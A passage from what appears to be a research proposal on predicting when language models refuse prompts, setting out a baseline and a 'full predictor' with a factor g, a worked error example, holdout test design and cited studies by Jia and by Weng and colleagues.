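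The full predictor multiplies the shift by a factor, g, that depends on the other three measurements. If g is always 1, the full predictor is the same as the baseline. The arbitration hypothesis predicts that g will be low when irrelevant rewording has a large effect. The chain-of-thought mapping also predicts a low g when the early probe is confident and different chains agree. The single-pass mapping doesn't make this second prediction, because the network may already have taken the facts into account before it starts to reason.

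If g is 0.4 for the prompt with a margin of 1, the predicted margin after the change is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, which gives a 45% chance of refusal. A simple measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted chance of refusal and the result, counting a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0. If the model refuses, the baseline's error is 0.78 and the full predictor's is 0.30. If the model answers, the errors are 0.01 and 0.20. The better predictor has the lower average error over many prompts.

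The test should hold out whole topics and whole models, not just random prompts. For a new model, both predictors would use the same small set of prompts to estimate the usual shift. The four measurements and the results must come from separate runs, or chance variation in the margin will look like sensitivity to the facts.

Jia's study is an encouraging precedent. It measures how often a model's action changes correctly with the decisive information, minus how often it changes with irrelevant information. Jia predicted whether each of six models would find the file that needed fixing for each of 300 reported software problems. A baseline that included each model's identity and confidence scored 0.873, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a combined measure of this kind raised the score to 0.935, and the improvement remained when Jia left out any one model.

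Predicting refusals would be harder. Jia's measure comes from tests of how models respond to decisive information, whereas the proposed predictor must work before anyone changes a fact. The patterns may also differ between models. When Weng and colleagues reworded their policies, mostly different cases changed for each model, with an overlap below 0.20 for every pair of models. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller models under one policy and the most affected under another. A predictor therefore needs testing under several rules, with fresh measurements for each model.

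If the full predictor did no better than the baseline on new models, the margin would be enough to explain these answers. If it did better, researchers could hold the facts fixed, vary the stakes or how much computation reasoning requires, and check whether g changed.
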